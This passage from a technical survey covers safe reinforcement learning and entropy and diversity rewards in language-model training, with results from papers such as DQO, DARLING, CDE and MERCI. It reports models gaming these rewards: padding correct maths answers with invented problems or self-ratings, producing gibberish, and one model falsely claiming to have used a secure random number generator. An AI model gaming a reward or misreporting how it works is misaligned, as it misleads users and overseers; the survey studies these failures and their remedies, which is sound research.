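Suppose a ball is at 0.85, the limit is 0.9, g is 0.1 and the agent proposes a velocity of 1. The predicted position is 0.95, so λ is 5 and the layer cuts the velocity to 0.5, which takes the ball exactly to 0.9.

Dalal and colleagues compared the safety layer with a penalty for approaching the walls in four simulated tasks, where an agent steers either a ball or a spaceship. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, and with each one a significant share of test episodes ended in a violation. The best width varied from task to task without a clear pattern. With the safety layer, no violations occurred in any of the ten runs of each task. The agents also learned faster, and in the spaceship tasks only those with the layer learned to reach the target.

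The count of zero violations was observed in experiments rather than proven, and it excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions used to train the layer for each task. Those episodes ended if the agent crossed a boundary. In a real plant, stopping at that point would require a backup controller. The formula also assumes that only one limit matters at a time and that a correction can prevent a violation within about one step. The researchers set the limits slightly inside the real walls to allow for momentum.

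*Guardian* (2025) starts from a rule that labels each action in each state as allowed or forbidden. The agent maximises reward plus entropy using only the allowed actions, so no bonus of any size can make it take a forbidden one. This protection depends on the quality of the rule, which someone has to supply.

### Exploring from a safe starting point

An agent with no information about its environment has no way to identify a safe first action. Guaranteeing safety during training therefore requires some prior knowledge, such as a reliable rule or a set of policies already known to be safe.

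As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, start from known safe policies, which might come from a simulator or human demonstrations. The agent learns a model of its environment that also estimates its own uncertainty. It then works in two phases:

1. It seeks out situations where the model is uncertain, using only policies whose cost would stay within the limit under every plausible version of the model.
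2. Once it has explored enough, it maximises the task reward under the same safety condition.

Exploration in the first phase also enlarges the set of safe policies. As the model's uncertainty shrinks, the worst plausible cost of an untried policy falls, and the agent can add that policy to the set.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode uses a safe policy. The proof requires the safe starting set, smooth dynamics and costs, random noise of a known kind, and a model with reliable error estimates. "Safe" here means that the *expected* total cost stays within a limit. If each collision costs 1 and the limit is 5, a policy that averages four collisions per episode counts as safe. The guarantee of good task performance covers only policies that the agent can reach by expanding from the starting set, so the agent may never find a better policy outside that reachable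 set.

In two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety penalties while exploring. A version that relied on the model's average prediction and an exploration method with no safety condition both incurred penalties. ActSafe earned a lower task reward than either because it was more cautious.

For robots that navigate from camera images, a group of neural networks replaced the model used in the proof. The robots first practiced for 200,000 steps in which safety violations didn't count. Afterwards they still broke the limits sometimes, but much less often than the comparison methods did.

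In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) replace the exploration bonus with a constraint on the agent's uncertainty. The agent must also satisfy the safety limits under every model in a finite sample of possible models. They report safe and efficient exploration in simulation and on real robots. Their proof of safety during learning holds only with high probability and for sufficiently regular environments.

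## Entropy bonuses in language model training

An entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading its probability more evenly across possible outputs. It is the standard way to keep a model exploring during reinforcement learning, but in language models it has often either had too little effect or made the output nonsensical.

### Why entropy falls

Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding tasks. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and gives each one a reward based on whether it is right or wrong. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, which some versions rescale. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

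Suppose a model solves problems by method A 80% of the time and method B 20% of the time. A works in 60% of attempts and B in 40%. The average reward is 0.56, so A's average advantage is +0.04 and B's is −0.16. Training shifts probability towards A, so B appears in fewer and fewer samples. Once B's share falls to 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight answers contain it.

Entropy falls when the answers a model already favours are also the better ones, which is usually the case. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, generally gave correct answers a higher probability than incorrect ones even before reinforcement learning. They trained it in several ways and tested it on five sets of maths problems. The average score is the share of single answers that were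 correct, and pass@64 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts.

| Training | Entropy | Average score | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Only answers with positive advantage | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Only answers with negative advantage | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

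Making four updates per batch instead of one raised the average score by less than a point and lowered pass@64 by three points. Training with only positive advantages left pass@64 slightly below that of the untrained model. The toy example illustrates the loss if some problems can be solved only by method B. When B's share is 20%, it is almost certain to appear in 64 attempts, but when its share is 0.1%, it appears in only about 6% of sets of 64 attempts.

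Low entropy also slows learning. When all the answers in a group are alike, they tend to earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a small search agent that stopped improving after its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps.

Higher entropy isn't always better. Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between entropy and pass@64 ranged from −0.32 to 0.59 across tests. On a coding test, the model's average score tended to rise as its entropy fell, with a correlation of −0.89.

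### The bonus, token by token

Let Hₜ be the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at position t in an answer, computed over the whole vocabulary. The bonus is the average of Hₜ over the answer's T tokens, multiplied by a weight a, so training maximises

J = J_RL + (a/T)·Σ Hₜ

where J_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective.

The entropy Hₜ does not distinguish sensible tokens from the rest. With natural logarithms, an even split between ten good tokens has an entropy of 2.3, while an even split over a vocabulary of 50,000 has an entropy of 10.8. Small shifts in probability also raise entropy more when they are spread across the vocabulary. If a model is certain of one token, moving 1% of its probability to a single sensible alternative raises entropy by 0.056, while spreading that 1% evenly over all the other tokens raises it by 0.164, nearly three times as much.

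Long answers make the damage worse, because the model can pick a nonsense token at any position, and one odd token makes the next harder to predict. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest that this uncertainty builds from token to token. They point out that entropy bonuses worked well on tasks such as simulated walking, where an agent controls three to six numbers for up to about a thousand steps, whereas a reasoning model chooses among hundreds of thousands of tokens for several thousand steps.

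*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) makes the vocabulary argument precise. The derivative of the entropy with respect to a token's probability p is −(1 + log p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, at least 40,000 must have a probability below 1 in 10,000, and the derivative for each of these is above 8.

A network adjusts a raw score for each token v, which then determines the token's probability π(v). The entropy bonus pushes that score up by π(v)·(−log π(v) − Hₜ), where Hₜ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at step t. The factor π(v) makes the push tiny while a token is very rare. But if the combined probability of 50,000 nonsense tokens grows from 0.01% to 1%, the total push on them grows roughly 75-fold. This may be why a run can look stable for a while before its entropy shoots up.

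### When entropy explodes

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus weight of 0.005 and saw entropy explode by step 40. Before training, entropy was high at only a few positions, often at words such as "Once" or "Then" that set the direction of the reasoning. Afterwards it was high almost everywhere. The model's probabilities for the first token were nearly uniform across the vocabulary, and its answers were largely meaningless strings of tokens. A weight of 0.001 avoided the explosion but did little to stop entropy from falling.

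An entropy bonus with the same weight can be too weak on one dataset and too strong on another. *Magistral* (2025), the AI company Mistral's account of its first reasoning models, describes tests on a model with 3 billion parameters. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained only on maths problems, but exploded at the same weight when it trained on a mixture of maths and code.

Entropy bonuses can also be hard to use with small datasets. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, compared five ways of keeping entropy up in Qwen3-1.7B-Base when only 32 training examples came from the subject of interest. With a plain entropy bonus, entropy exploded late in training. The model averaged 42.79 in medicine, 34.43 in physics and 38.27 in code, the lowest of the five in physics and code. These scores were still within a point of the closest run without any entropy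 method, which scored higher in medicine (43.04) and physics (35.34) but lower in code (37.36).

### Surges in agent training

Entropy can also surge without a bonus. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (Li, Im and Li, 2026) reports this in language models trained to do household tasks in a text-based world and to buy products on a simulated shopping site. Entropy fell as the models learned the required format for actions, then rose sharply, subsided and rose again.

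Li and colleagues trace these surges to the ordinary reinforcement learning update. In these tasks, the network represents successful and failed attempts similarly, so an update that makes a failed attempt less likely also makes successful ones less likely. This interference lowers the probability of the model's most likely behaviour, which flattens the distribution. As the attempts become more varied, the interference weakens and entropy falls until the attempts become similar again.

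During the surges, reward often stalled or dropped. The models repeated sentences and chose product features that weren't on the page. Some of these behaviors continued after the surges, because an attempt with repeated sentences could still end in the right purchase and earn the reward.

In the worst case, Llama3.2-1B's reward on the shopping site collapsed to zero after a surge in entropy, and its final success rate was 0%. Adding a training term that made successful and failed attempts easier to tell apart inside the network raised this to 79.69%. The collapse also depended on the algorithm, since a different one reached 75% without the extra term. A fixed entropy bonus would have kept pushing entropy up during a surge in any of these runs.

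### Does a fixed bonus have a stable setting?

Verma concludes that a single bonus applied to every token has no stable setting. The pressure towards collapse changes during training while the bonus stays the same, so a weight that balances the two at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400.

Taken literally, this claim is too strong. If the reward were fixed, any positive weight would have a single best policy, as the closed-form result for entropy bonuses implies. But that policy can shift sharply when reward differences grow or shrink. Suppose that at one position, a sensible token earns Δ more than each of 50,000 nonsense tokens. Under the best policy, the odds of nonsense are 50,000·exp(−Δ/a), where a is the weight. Nonsense makes up 0.01% of choices when Δ is 20 times a, and 69% when Δ is 10 times a.

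When a model's answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero, so the reward has no effect and only the entropy bonus still acts. This makes an entropy explosion hard to reverse, because a model that writes nonsense gets every answer wrong and the reward no longer counteracts the bonus.

The experiments support a weaker claim, that a weight that works on one dataset may not work on another. Magistral's two runs show this directly. Jiang and colleagues tested two weights a factor of five apart, so a value between them might work. Jin and colleagues used weights of 0.001 and 0.002 on the same model, and both weights reduced the fall in entropy and the model's overconfidence. Yang and colleagues note that other researchers have had strong results both with and without an entropy bonus. Verma's evidence comes from a few runs of one agent.

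The weight on the entropy bonus can be adjusted during training as entropy changes. Jin and colleagues tested a rule that raises the weight a little whenever entropy is below a target, lowers it otherwise, and switches the bonus off above the target. With the target set to the model's entropy before training, about 0.37, the average score was 45.4% and pass@64 was 73.8%, both better than GRPO with four updates per batch. With a target of 0.2, the average score was only 43.1%, so the method still depends on a well-chosen target.

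*Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) also bases the target on the initial entropy, and adjusts the weight to the difficulty of each problem. It reports better single-answer accuracy and pass@k on maths than strong alternatives. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) keeps the changing weight within fixed limits and computes entropy over a reduced set of tokens. This avoided explosions in entropy and answer length.

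### A higher clipping limit

Another approach drops the bonus and loosens a restriction that makes it hard for rare tokens to become more likely. GRPO normally *clips* its updates, so once a token's probability reaches 1.2 times its value when the model wrote the answer, the objective stops rewarding further increases. A token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching this limit, but a token at 1% reaches it at 1.2%. *Clip-higher* raises the upper limit, typically to 1.28. This only helps tokens in answers with a positive advantage, so gibberish doesn't benefit unless it appears in an answer that scores well.

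Mistral's researchers chose this method over an entropy bonus. They adjusted the upper limit by hand between 1.26 and 1.28 for the larger model and used 1.3 for the smaller one, which started with much lower entropy. They also dropped the KL penalty, which they found mainly hindered training. The larger model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 26.8% to 73.6%, but the whole training recipe contributed to that gain.

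Clip-higher can raise entropy too little or too much. In Verma's search agent, it delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it pushed entropy up to 0.54, above the starting level. Its pass@64 was 73.8%, higher than that of GRPO with four updates per batch, but its average score was a point lower than GRPO's, at 44.0%.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar overshoot in Qwen3-8B-Base. Raising the limit from 1.20 to 1.28 lifted the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 32.29% to 39.69%. But entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and erratic after step 100, while accuracy levelled off. The extra entropy was no longer producing varied reasoning. Early in training, the positions where the model was uncertain often held words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 stock words such as "so" and "let"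 had replaced them.

### Bonuses for selected tokens

Yang and colleagues argue for applying an entropy bonus to particular tokens, since uncertainty is concentrated at a few positions where the reasoning could branch. Jiang and colleagues' method, SIREN, does this in three steps:

1. At each position, it computes entropy only over the likeliest tokens, taking just enough of them to cover a set share of the probability.
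2. It applies the bonus only at the positions in each answer where this entropy is highest.
3. It replaces "more entropy is better" with a penalty on the squared gap between the current entropy and its value at the start of training.

On five maths tests, SIREN averaged 46.1% when scored on single answers, compared with 44.5% for a plain entropy bonus at the safe weight of 0.001. When the most common of several answers was scored instead, SIREN averaged 54.6% and the plain bonus 49.2%. SIREN's largest headline gain was 6.6 points over the best rival on each of two AIME tests, or two more problems out of 30 on each.

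Without SIREN's third step, which sets a target for entropy, entropy rose far too high even at a bonus weight of 0.0001, and the single-answer score fell to 30.6%. Restricting the bonus to plausible tokens at important positions was therefore not enough to control entropy, probably because the set of most likely tokens grows as the distribution flattens, so the bonus applies to more of the vocabulary. The third step alone scored 43.6% on single answers and 52.3% by majority vote. Most of the stability seems to come from the target, while the selection of tokens adds accuracy.

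### A different baseline

Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to the group average that GRPO subtracts from each reward. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, and training lowers the probability of the six wrong ones. The lost probability goes to everything else, including tokens the model never sampled. In their runs, answers with negative advantages caused most of the growth in entropy. This fits Jin and colleagues' finding that positive advantages drive entropy collapse.

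One remedy is to use a quantile of the group's rewards as the baseline instead of the average. At the default setting, the baseline is 0 when at most 60% of the answers are right, so training reinforces the right answers and ignores the wrong ones. Above 60%, the baseline is 1, and training only discourages the wrong answers. With this method, about 80% of answers have no effect on training.

Adding the quantile baseline to clip-higher raised Qwen3-8B-Base's single-answer score on the 2024 AIME from 39.69% to 48.23%. Pass@16 rose only from 71.23% to 71.63%, so the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. The baseline made a few other combinations slightly worse. With one algorithm on a 30-billion-parameter model, pass@16 on an easier competition fell from 99.39% to 97.21%.

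Wu and colleagues prove that, for a small, idealised update, the quantile baseline produces the lowest entropy change of any baseline from 0 to 1 on hard problems, and the highest on easy ones. They call the method "explosion-proof" and "collapse-proof", but the proof doesn't show that entropy stays within a safe range over a whole run. The developer also has to pick the quantile by checking whether entropy is currently too high or too low.

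### Matching a pattern of entropy

Liu and colleagues' method, HEAL, rewards a pattern of entropy instead of an amount. It mixes the 32 examples from the target subject with 384 common-sense questions and records how entropy rises and falls over each answer. An answer in the target subject earns one extra point if the other answer with the most similar pattern is to a common-sense question, not one in the target subject. Because the extra reward is either 0 or 1, a model can't keep raising it by becoming more uncertain.

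HEAL scored 44.67 in medicine, 37.20 in physics and 41.28 in code, beating the plain bonus by two to three points in each. It roughly matched or beat training the same small model on 1,000 examples from each subject. In larger models, HEAL did worse than this training in medicine. Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, scored 50.82 with HEAL and 56.70 with the 1,000 examples.

Liu and colleagues report no overshoot, but they tested only models of up to 4 billion parameters. The model in training also generates the common-sense answers, so if entropy collapsed or exploded on those questions, HEAL would reward the same change in the target subject. The extra point doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong answer with the right pattern of entropy gets the same reward as a correct answer without it.

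## Rewards for answers that differ from the others

An entropy bonus acts on token probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish a new way of solving a problem from a new way of wording the same solution. A *diversity reward* instead scores a whole answer on how much it differs from the others in its GRPO group. Several measures of that difference have rewarded text unrelated to the question.

### Diversity as a volume

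Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO), the method that Chen and colleagues tried on maths problems, works in four steps:

1. The policy writes k answers to a prompt, usually four.
2. A separate model computes an embedding of each answer, scaled to have length 1.
3. A k-by-k matrix L records how similar each pair of answers is. Each entry is the dot product of two embeddings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.
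4. The objective adds the logarithm of the determinant of this matrix to the answers' total quality reward.

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape whose edges are the embeddings. With two answers, that shape is a parallelogram. If the two answers' similarity is s, the rows of L are (1, s) and (s, 1), and the determinant is 1 − s². Two near-copies with a similarity of 0.95 give 0.0975, and two different answers with a similarity of 0.2 give 0.96.

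As answers become more alike and s approaches 1, the determinant approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit, so a single group of near-copies can outweigh everything else in the objective. Chen and colleagues found that this destabilised training and that only a carefully chosen weight worked. To remedy this, they added the identity matrix I, which adds 1 to each diagonal entry. For two answers, the determinant becomes 4 − s².

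| Similarity of the two answers | log det(L) | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −∞ | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | −2.33 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | −0.04 | 1.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 |

The objective is then

E[Σᵢ r(x, yᵢ) + α·log det(L + I)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the quality reward, α is the weight on diversity and β is the weight on the KL penalty. At α = 1, and ignoring the KL penalty, the different pair scores higher unless the near-copies have a total quality at least 0.25 higher. Without the identity matrix, the near-copies would need a lead of 2.29.

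DQO credits each answer with the amount the diversity term would fall if that answer were missing. In the example, each near-copy gets 0.44 and each of the different answers gets 0.68. An answer can never get more than log 2, or about 0.69, because the embeddings all have length 1. Once an answer is unrelated to the others, making it stranger doesn't increase its credit, whereas a surprisal bonus has no upper limit.

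### Why average distance gives two clusters

A simpler diversity score is the average distance between pairs of answers, but it can be higher for two answers each given twice than for four different answers. Suppose distance is 1 minus similarity, and four answers form two pairs of identical answers, with the embeddings of one pair pointing in the opposite direction to those of the other. The two pairings of identical answers have a distance of 0 and the other four pairings have a distance of 2, so the average is 1.33. Four unrelated answers have an average distance of only 1.

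The determinant reverses this ranking. With the identity matrix added, it is 5 for the two clusters and 16 for the four unrelated answers. Real text embeddings seldom point in exactly opposite directions, but a policy can still raise the average distance by moving its answers to two extremes.

Chen and colleagues tested both scores by asking models to recommend a city to visit and give a reason. They sampled each trained model 100 times.

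| Training reward | Cities recommended |
|---|---|
| Quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Quality and average distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Quality and determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each |

In a test with only one prompt, rewarding average distance produced two dominant cities, as the theory predicts. Rewarding the determinant produced eleven cities, but three of them made up 86% of the recommendations. The chance that two recommendations named the same city was about 94% with the quality reward alone, 38% with average distance and 29% with the determinant. On this measure, most of the improvement came from having any diversity reward.

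### A correct answer followed by another problem

On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, DQO with an outcome reward led the model to pad its output with irrelevant text after a correct answer, as described earlier.

In one example, the model correctly answered 110 to a question about how many coins a girl named Gretchen had. It then wrote itself a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and began working on it.

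The two-answer example shows how adding unrelated text can increase the reward. Suppose two correct solutions have a similarity of 0.95, and unrelated endings reduce it to 0.2. The diversity credit for each solution rises from 0.44 to 0.68, while its outcome reward stays the same. Grade-school problems often have only one or two sensible solutions, so adding text is a much easier way to change the embedding than finding a new method.

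The researchers then multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the answer and the prompt. Text about powers of 5 has little in common with a question about coins, so it should have received a smaller reward. The model instead added text that was superficially related to the prompt. For example, after correctly working out how many hours Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, it made up and solved a problem about how long he walked his dog.

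A learned reward model stopped the padding because it scored the whole answer instead of checking the final number. With this reward, DQO gave a correct answer 76.3% of the time on GSM8K, about the same as training without the diversity term (76.8%). Its pass@10 was 91.2%, compared with 87.9% without the term. Raising the diversity weight to 5 increased accuracy to 77.7% and pass@10 to 93.3%, so greater diversity didn't reduce accuracy on these problems.

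The remedy, a reward model, lacks much of the appeal of outcome rewards, which are easy to compute and hard to game on the final answer. Chen and colleagues list the need for a reward model as a limitation of DQO. A reward model can also make mistakes, and a diversity reward encourages the policy to produce any irrelevant text that the reward model doesn't penalize.

### The price of more diversity

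Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off on Dolly, a collection of general instructions, using a language model with about a billion parameters. *Distinct-4* is the share of unique four-word sequences in a set of answers, so a higher value means more varied wording. A reward model scored quality.

| Diversity weight α | Distinct-4 | Quality of one answer | Best of ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
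| 0 | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.84 | 8.79 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 5.47 | 8.56 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 5.42 | 8.69 |

Giving the diversity term a weight of 1 improved both diversity and quality over training on the quality reward alone. Raising the weight to 2 increased distinct-4 from 0.69 to 0.82 but cut the quality of a single answer from 5.92 to 5.42, which is lower than without the diversity term. The best of ten answers was almost as good as at a weight of 1. The higher weight is therefore better suited to people who choose from several answers than to those who read only the first.

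The size of the drop in quality is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the same two settings score 6.56 and 6.41, a difference of 0.15 instead of 0.50.

Reducing the weight of the identity matrix, which is added for numerical stability, harmed quality far more. When Chen and colleagues reduced it from 1 to 0.1 at α = 1, distinct-4 rose to 0.96, but the quality of a single answer fell from 6.56 to 3.44, and that of the best of ten fell from 8.74 to 6.38. The weight also controls how strongly the objective favours diversity. In the two-answer example, the same reduction widens the gap between the near-copies and the different pair from 0.25 to 1.34, about as much as raising α above 5 would.

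Varied wording is also a poor guide to useful variety. On GSM8K, a rival method that gives higher rewards to less likely answers reached a distinct-4 of 0.86, about twice DQO's 0.42, but its pass@10 was 80.4%, lower than with no diversity reward. People did notice the variety that DQO produced. In a small study with 18 prompts, their average preference never favored the answers of the model trained on quality alone.

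### Testing whether two answers mean the same

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier to detect directly whether two answers have the same meaning, so the reward does not need embeddings. They called the method DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning. For general prompts, they trained the classifier on people's judgements of about 1,000 pairs of answers, and its output matched people's judgements on 78% of new pairs.

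For maths, the researchers asked a large language model whether pairs of solutions used different strategies, then trained a smaller classifier on its answers. The classifier agreed with the larger model on 89% of 200 new pairs. This shows that the classifier learned to imitate the larger model's judgements, but it doesn't tell us how often a mathematician would agree with them.

An answer's diversity is the share of other answers in the group that differ from it in meaning. Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of the "bug" jokes differs from two of the other three, so it scores 2/3. The remaining two jokes differ from all the others and score 1. DARLING multiplies this number by the quality reward:

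reward = quality × diversity

Suppose all eight answers to a maths problem are correct, seven using algebra and one using geometry. With an outcome reward, this group gives plain GRPO no training signal because every advantage is zero. Under DARLING, each algebra solution gets a reward of 1/7 and the geometry solution gets 1. The average is 0.25, so the advantage is +0.75 for the geometry solution and about −0.11 for each algebra solution. Training therefore makes the geometry method more likely and the algebra method less likely, even though both are correct.

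Multiplying the reward by the diversity term ensures that a wrong answer with a reward of 0 still gets 0, however original it is. It also removes the need to choose a weight for the diversity term. But when a learned reward model gives negative scores, a bad answer keeps its full negative score if it differs from all the others and gets zero if it matches them all, so the model can avoid a penalty by copying.

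### What DARLING gained

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The number of distinct answers comes from a benchmark in which models answer each question several times. The win rate is how often an automated judge preferred the trained model's answers to another model's, adjusted for length. A different automated judge produced the creative-writing rating.

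| Model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Original model | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| 8 billion parameters | GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| 8 billion parameters | DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| 70 billion parameters | Original model | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| 70 billion parameters | GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1,261 |
| 70 billion parameters | DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1,531 |

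DARLING improved quality more than GRPO did while keeping or increasing the original models' diversity. But part of the difference in quality arose because DARLING didn't divide each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, as the GRPO runs did. That division magnifies small, noisy differences between answers. Removing it from GRPO raised the smaller model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%, which is more than half of DARLING's apparent gain over GRPO. The number of distinct answers rose only from 2.08 to 2.28, so the diversity reward still accounts for most of the gain in variety.

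The benchmark for distinct answers uses a classifier trained on the same human judgements as the one in DARLING's training reward. A model that learned to exploit the reward classifier's mistakes might therefore also score well on the benchmark.

Some sample answers suggest that the classifier can count a model's answers as different even when they give the user little more choice. When a user asked for one shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning, the original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with a long explanation. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because they give different reasons. When asked to pick a number, the trained model chose 53 in two of four answers and falsely claimed to have used a secure random number generator.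 The quality reward may also have encouraged these explanations, so the examples don't show that the diversity term alone caused them.

On four sets of competition maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DARLING had a single-answer accuracy of 26.9%, compared with 23.4% under GRPO. Its pass@128 was 61.0%, compared with 53.4%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 points on single answers and 10.2 points on pass@128. The smaller model gained most on the hardest competition, where pass@128 was 39.2% with DARLING and 26.7% with GRPO. The GRPO score was slightly lower than the model's score before training.

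### Padding again, with a count of new phrases

Li and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a simpler measure of diversity, the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On writing tasks, this kept the quality gains but produced 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 with the classifier.

On maths, the diversity reward led to the same kind of padding that Chen and colleagues had seen. After solving a geometry problem, a model added sections on lessons learned, difficult parts and a rating of its own performance. Other answers switched language. Single-answer accuracy averaged 22.5%, one percentage point below GRPO without a diversity reward.

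This model was trained with a reward of quality multiplied by diversity, so multiplying the two doesn't prevent padding. When the model adds irrelevant text to a correct answer, the outcome reward stays at 1 and the new phrases raise the diversity score. The classifier reduces the reward for padding because it was trained on labels for the solution method, which a diary entry after the answer doesn't change.

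Whether Li and colleagues added or multiplied the quality and diversity scores mattered less. When they put the scores on a common scale and added them, the smaller model had a win rate of 53.2% and averaged 5.23 distinct answers. When they multiplied the scores, the figures were 55.2% and 5.49. A separate creative-writing test showed no clear difference between the two methods.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* turns a reward for variety within a group of answers into potential-based shaping. Preference methods for stories instead train on unusual answers that are also good.

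### Paying for surprising answers

Other rewards try to carry the curiosity of game-playing agents over to language models. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for curiosity-driven exploration, tested two of them. The first rewards an answer that the current policy was unlikely to write. Its bonus B is the average surprisal per token:

B = −(1/T)·Σ log π(yₜ)

where T is the number of tokens and π(yₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the token it chose at position t. Unlike an entropy bonus, which depends on all the tokens the model could have chosen, this one depends on the token actually chosen. A confident mistake therefore earns a smaller bonus than a hesitant one. Averaging also means that an answer doesn't earn more just by being longer.

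Gibberish is the obvious way to inflate the bonus. Dai and colleagues warn that an unrestricted version could reward surprising but poor answers, so they cap the bonus at a fraction of the quality reward:

total reward = r + ω·min(|r|/κ, α·B)

where r is the quality reward, α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap and ω is a weight that falls during training. If κ is 5 and ω is 1, a correct answer with r = 1 can earn at most 1.2, and a wrong answer with r = −1 can do no better than −0.8. A surprising wrong answer can never outscore a correct one.

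The cap offers less protection when every answer in a group is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the −1 that all the answers share and leaves only the differences in their bonuses. The most surprising wrong answers then get a positive advantage. If the algorithm also divides by the spread of rewards in the group, even small differences can have a large effect.

This helps explain why the bonus had to be reduced during training. Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over four maths tests. The model scored 48.2% both with plain GRPO and with a constant bonus weight, and with the constant weight its entropy kept fluctuating. Reducing the weight steadily gave 48.7%, while a strong early bonus followed by an abrupt cut gave 50.6%.

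The bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones throughout training. Without it, this difference was present at the start of GRPO training but gradually disappeared. The gain in accuracy is harder to judge because two of the four tests are competitions with only 30 problems each.

The second reward in CDE uses a *critic*, a network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several output heads, trained each on a different random part of the data, and rewarded the policy when the heads' predictions disagreed. This reward is a version of the disagreement bonus used in Mountain Car. Strange text could increase it at first, because the heads have been trained on little similar text, but their predictions should agree once they have been trained on enough failed answers containing such text. The average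 disagreement did fall during training.

The algorithm scored 46.5% without the bonus. With the bonus, it scored 46.6% using two heads and 48.5% using four, but sixteen heads raised the score only to 48.6%.

### Counting visits to similar text

A bonus can also reward reasoning that the model has rarely produced. In a small maze, an agent can count its visits to each square and receive a smaller bonus each time. A language model almost never writes the same long text twice, so with a plain count, nearly every long text would count as new.

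Dai and colleagues first tried grouping similar chains of reasoning. They turned each chain into an embedding, assigned it to one of a fixed set of cells and counted the chains in each cell. Most chains fell into the same cell or a few neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished between them.

In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated the counts by tossing coins. Their method, MERCI, uses a second copy of the language model with a small added network. Each time the policy reaches a point in its text, the method tosses 20 coins, scoring heads as 1 and tails as −1, and trains the network to predict the results from the text so far. Because the tosses are random, the network's best prediction is the average of all the tosses it has seen at that point.

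After one visit, each average is either 1 or −1, so its square is 1. After four visits, heads and tails have partly cancelled, and the expected square is 1/4; after n visits, it is 1/n. The squared size of the network's prediction therefore estimates how rarely the model has been in a similar situation. The coins' randomness doesn't create a noisy-TV problem because the bonus depends on the prediction, which shrinks with experience, rather than on the prediction error.

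The network tends to give high values to new lines of reasoning, specialised mathematical terms and computer code. Rewarding code is a problem because code doesn't help a model that can't run it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may also get the bonus by producing meaningless repetition or rare characters.

MERCI filters the bonus in three steps. The first keeps only the highest-scoring tokens in each answer, 30% of them in the maths runs. The second discards isolated high scores and keeps runs of neighbouring tokens. The third removes the bonus from irrelevant content, such as code in maths answers. A cap then prevents the bonus from changing an answer's advantage by more than half its original size. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and so is the cap. This closes the gap in CDE's protection, but it also means that MERCI provides no help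 on a problem until the model has solved it at least once.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, MERCI raised average accuracy on six maths tests from 40.5% under GRPO to 42.2%. Without the filter for irrelevant content, accuracy fell to 38.9%, below GRPO alone. Average pass@k rose from 65.8% to 67.4% with all the filters, but was only 63.8% without that one. The method therefore depends on someone noticing how the model inflates its bonus, much as Song and Elgammal had to penalise each new shortcut in their handbag images.

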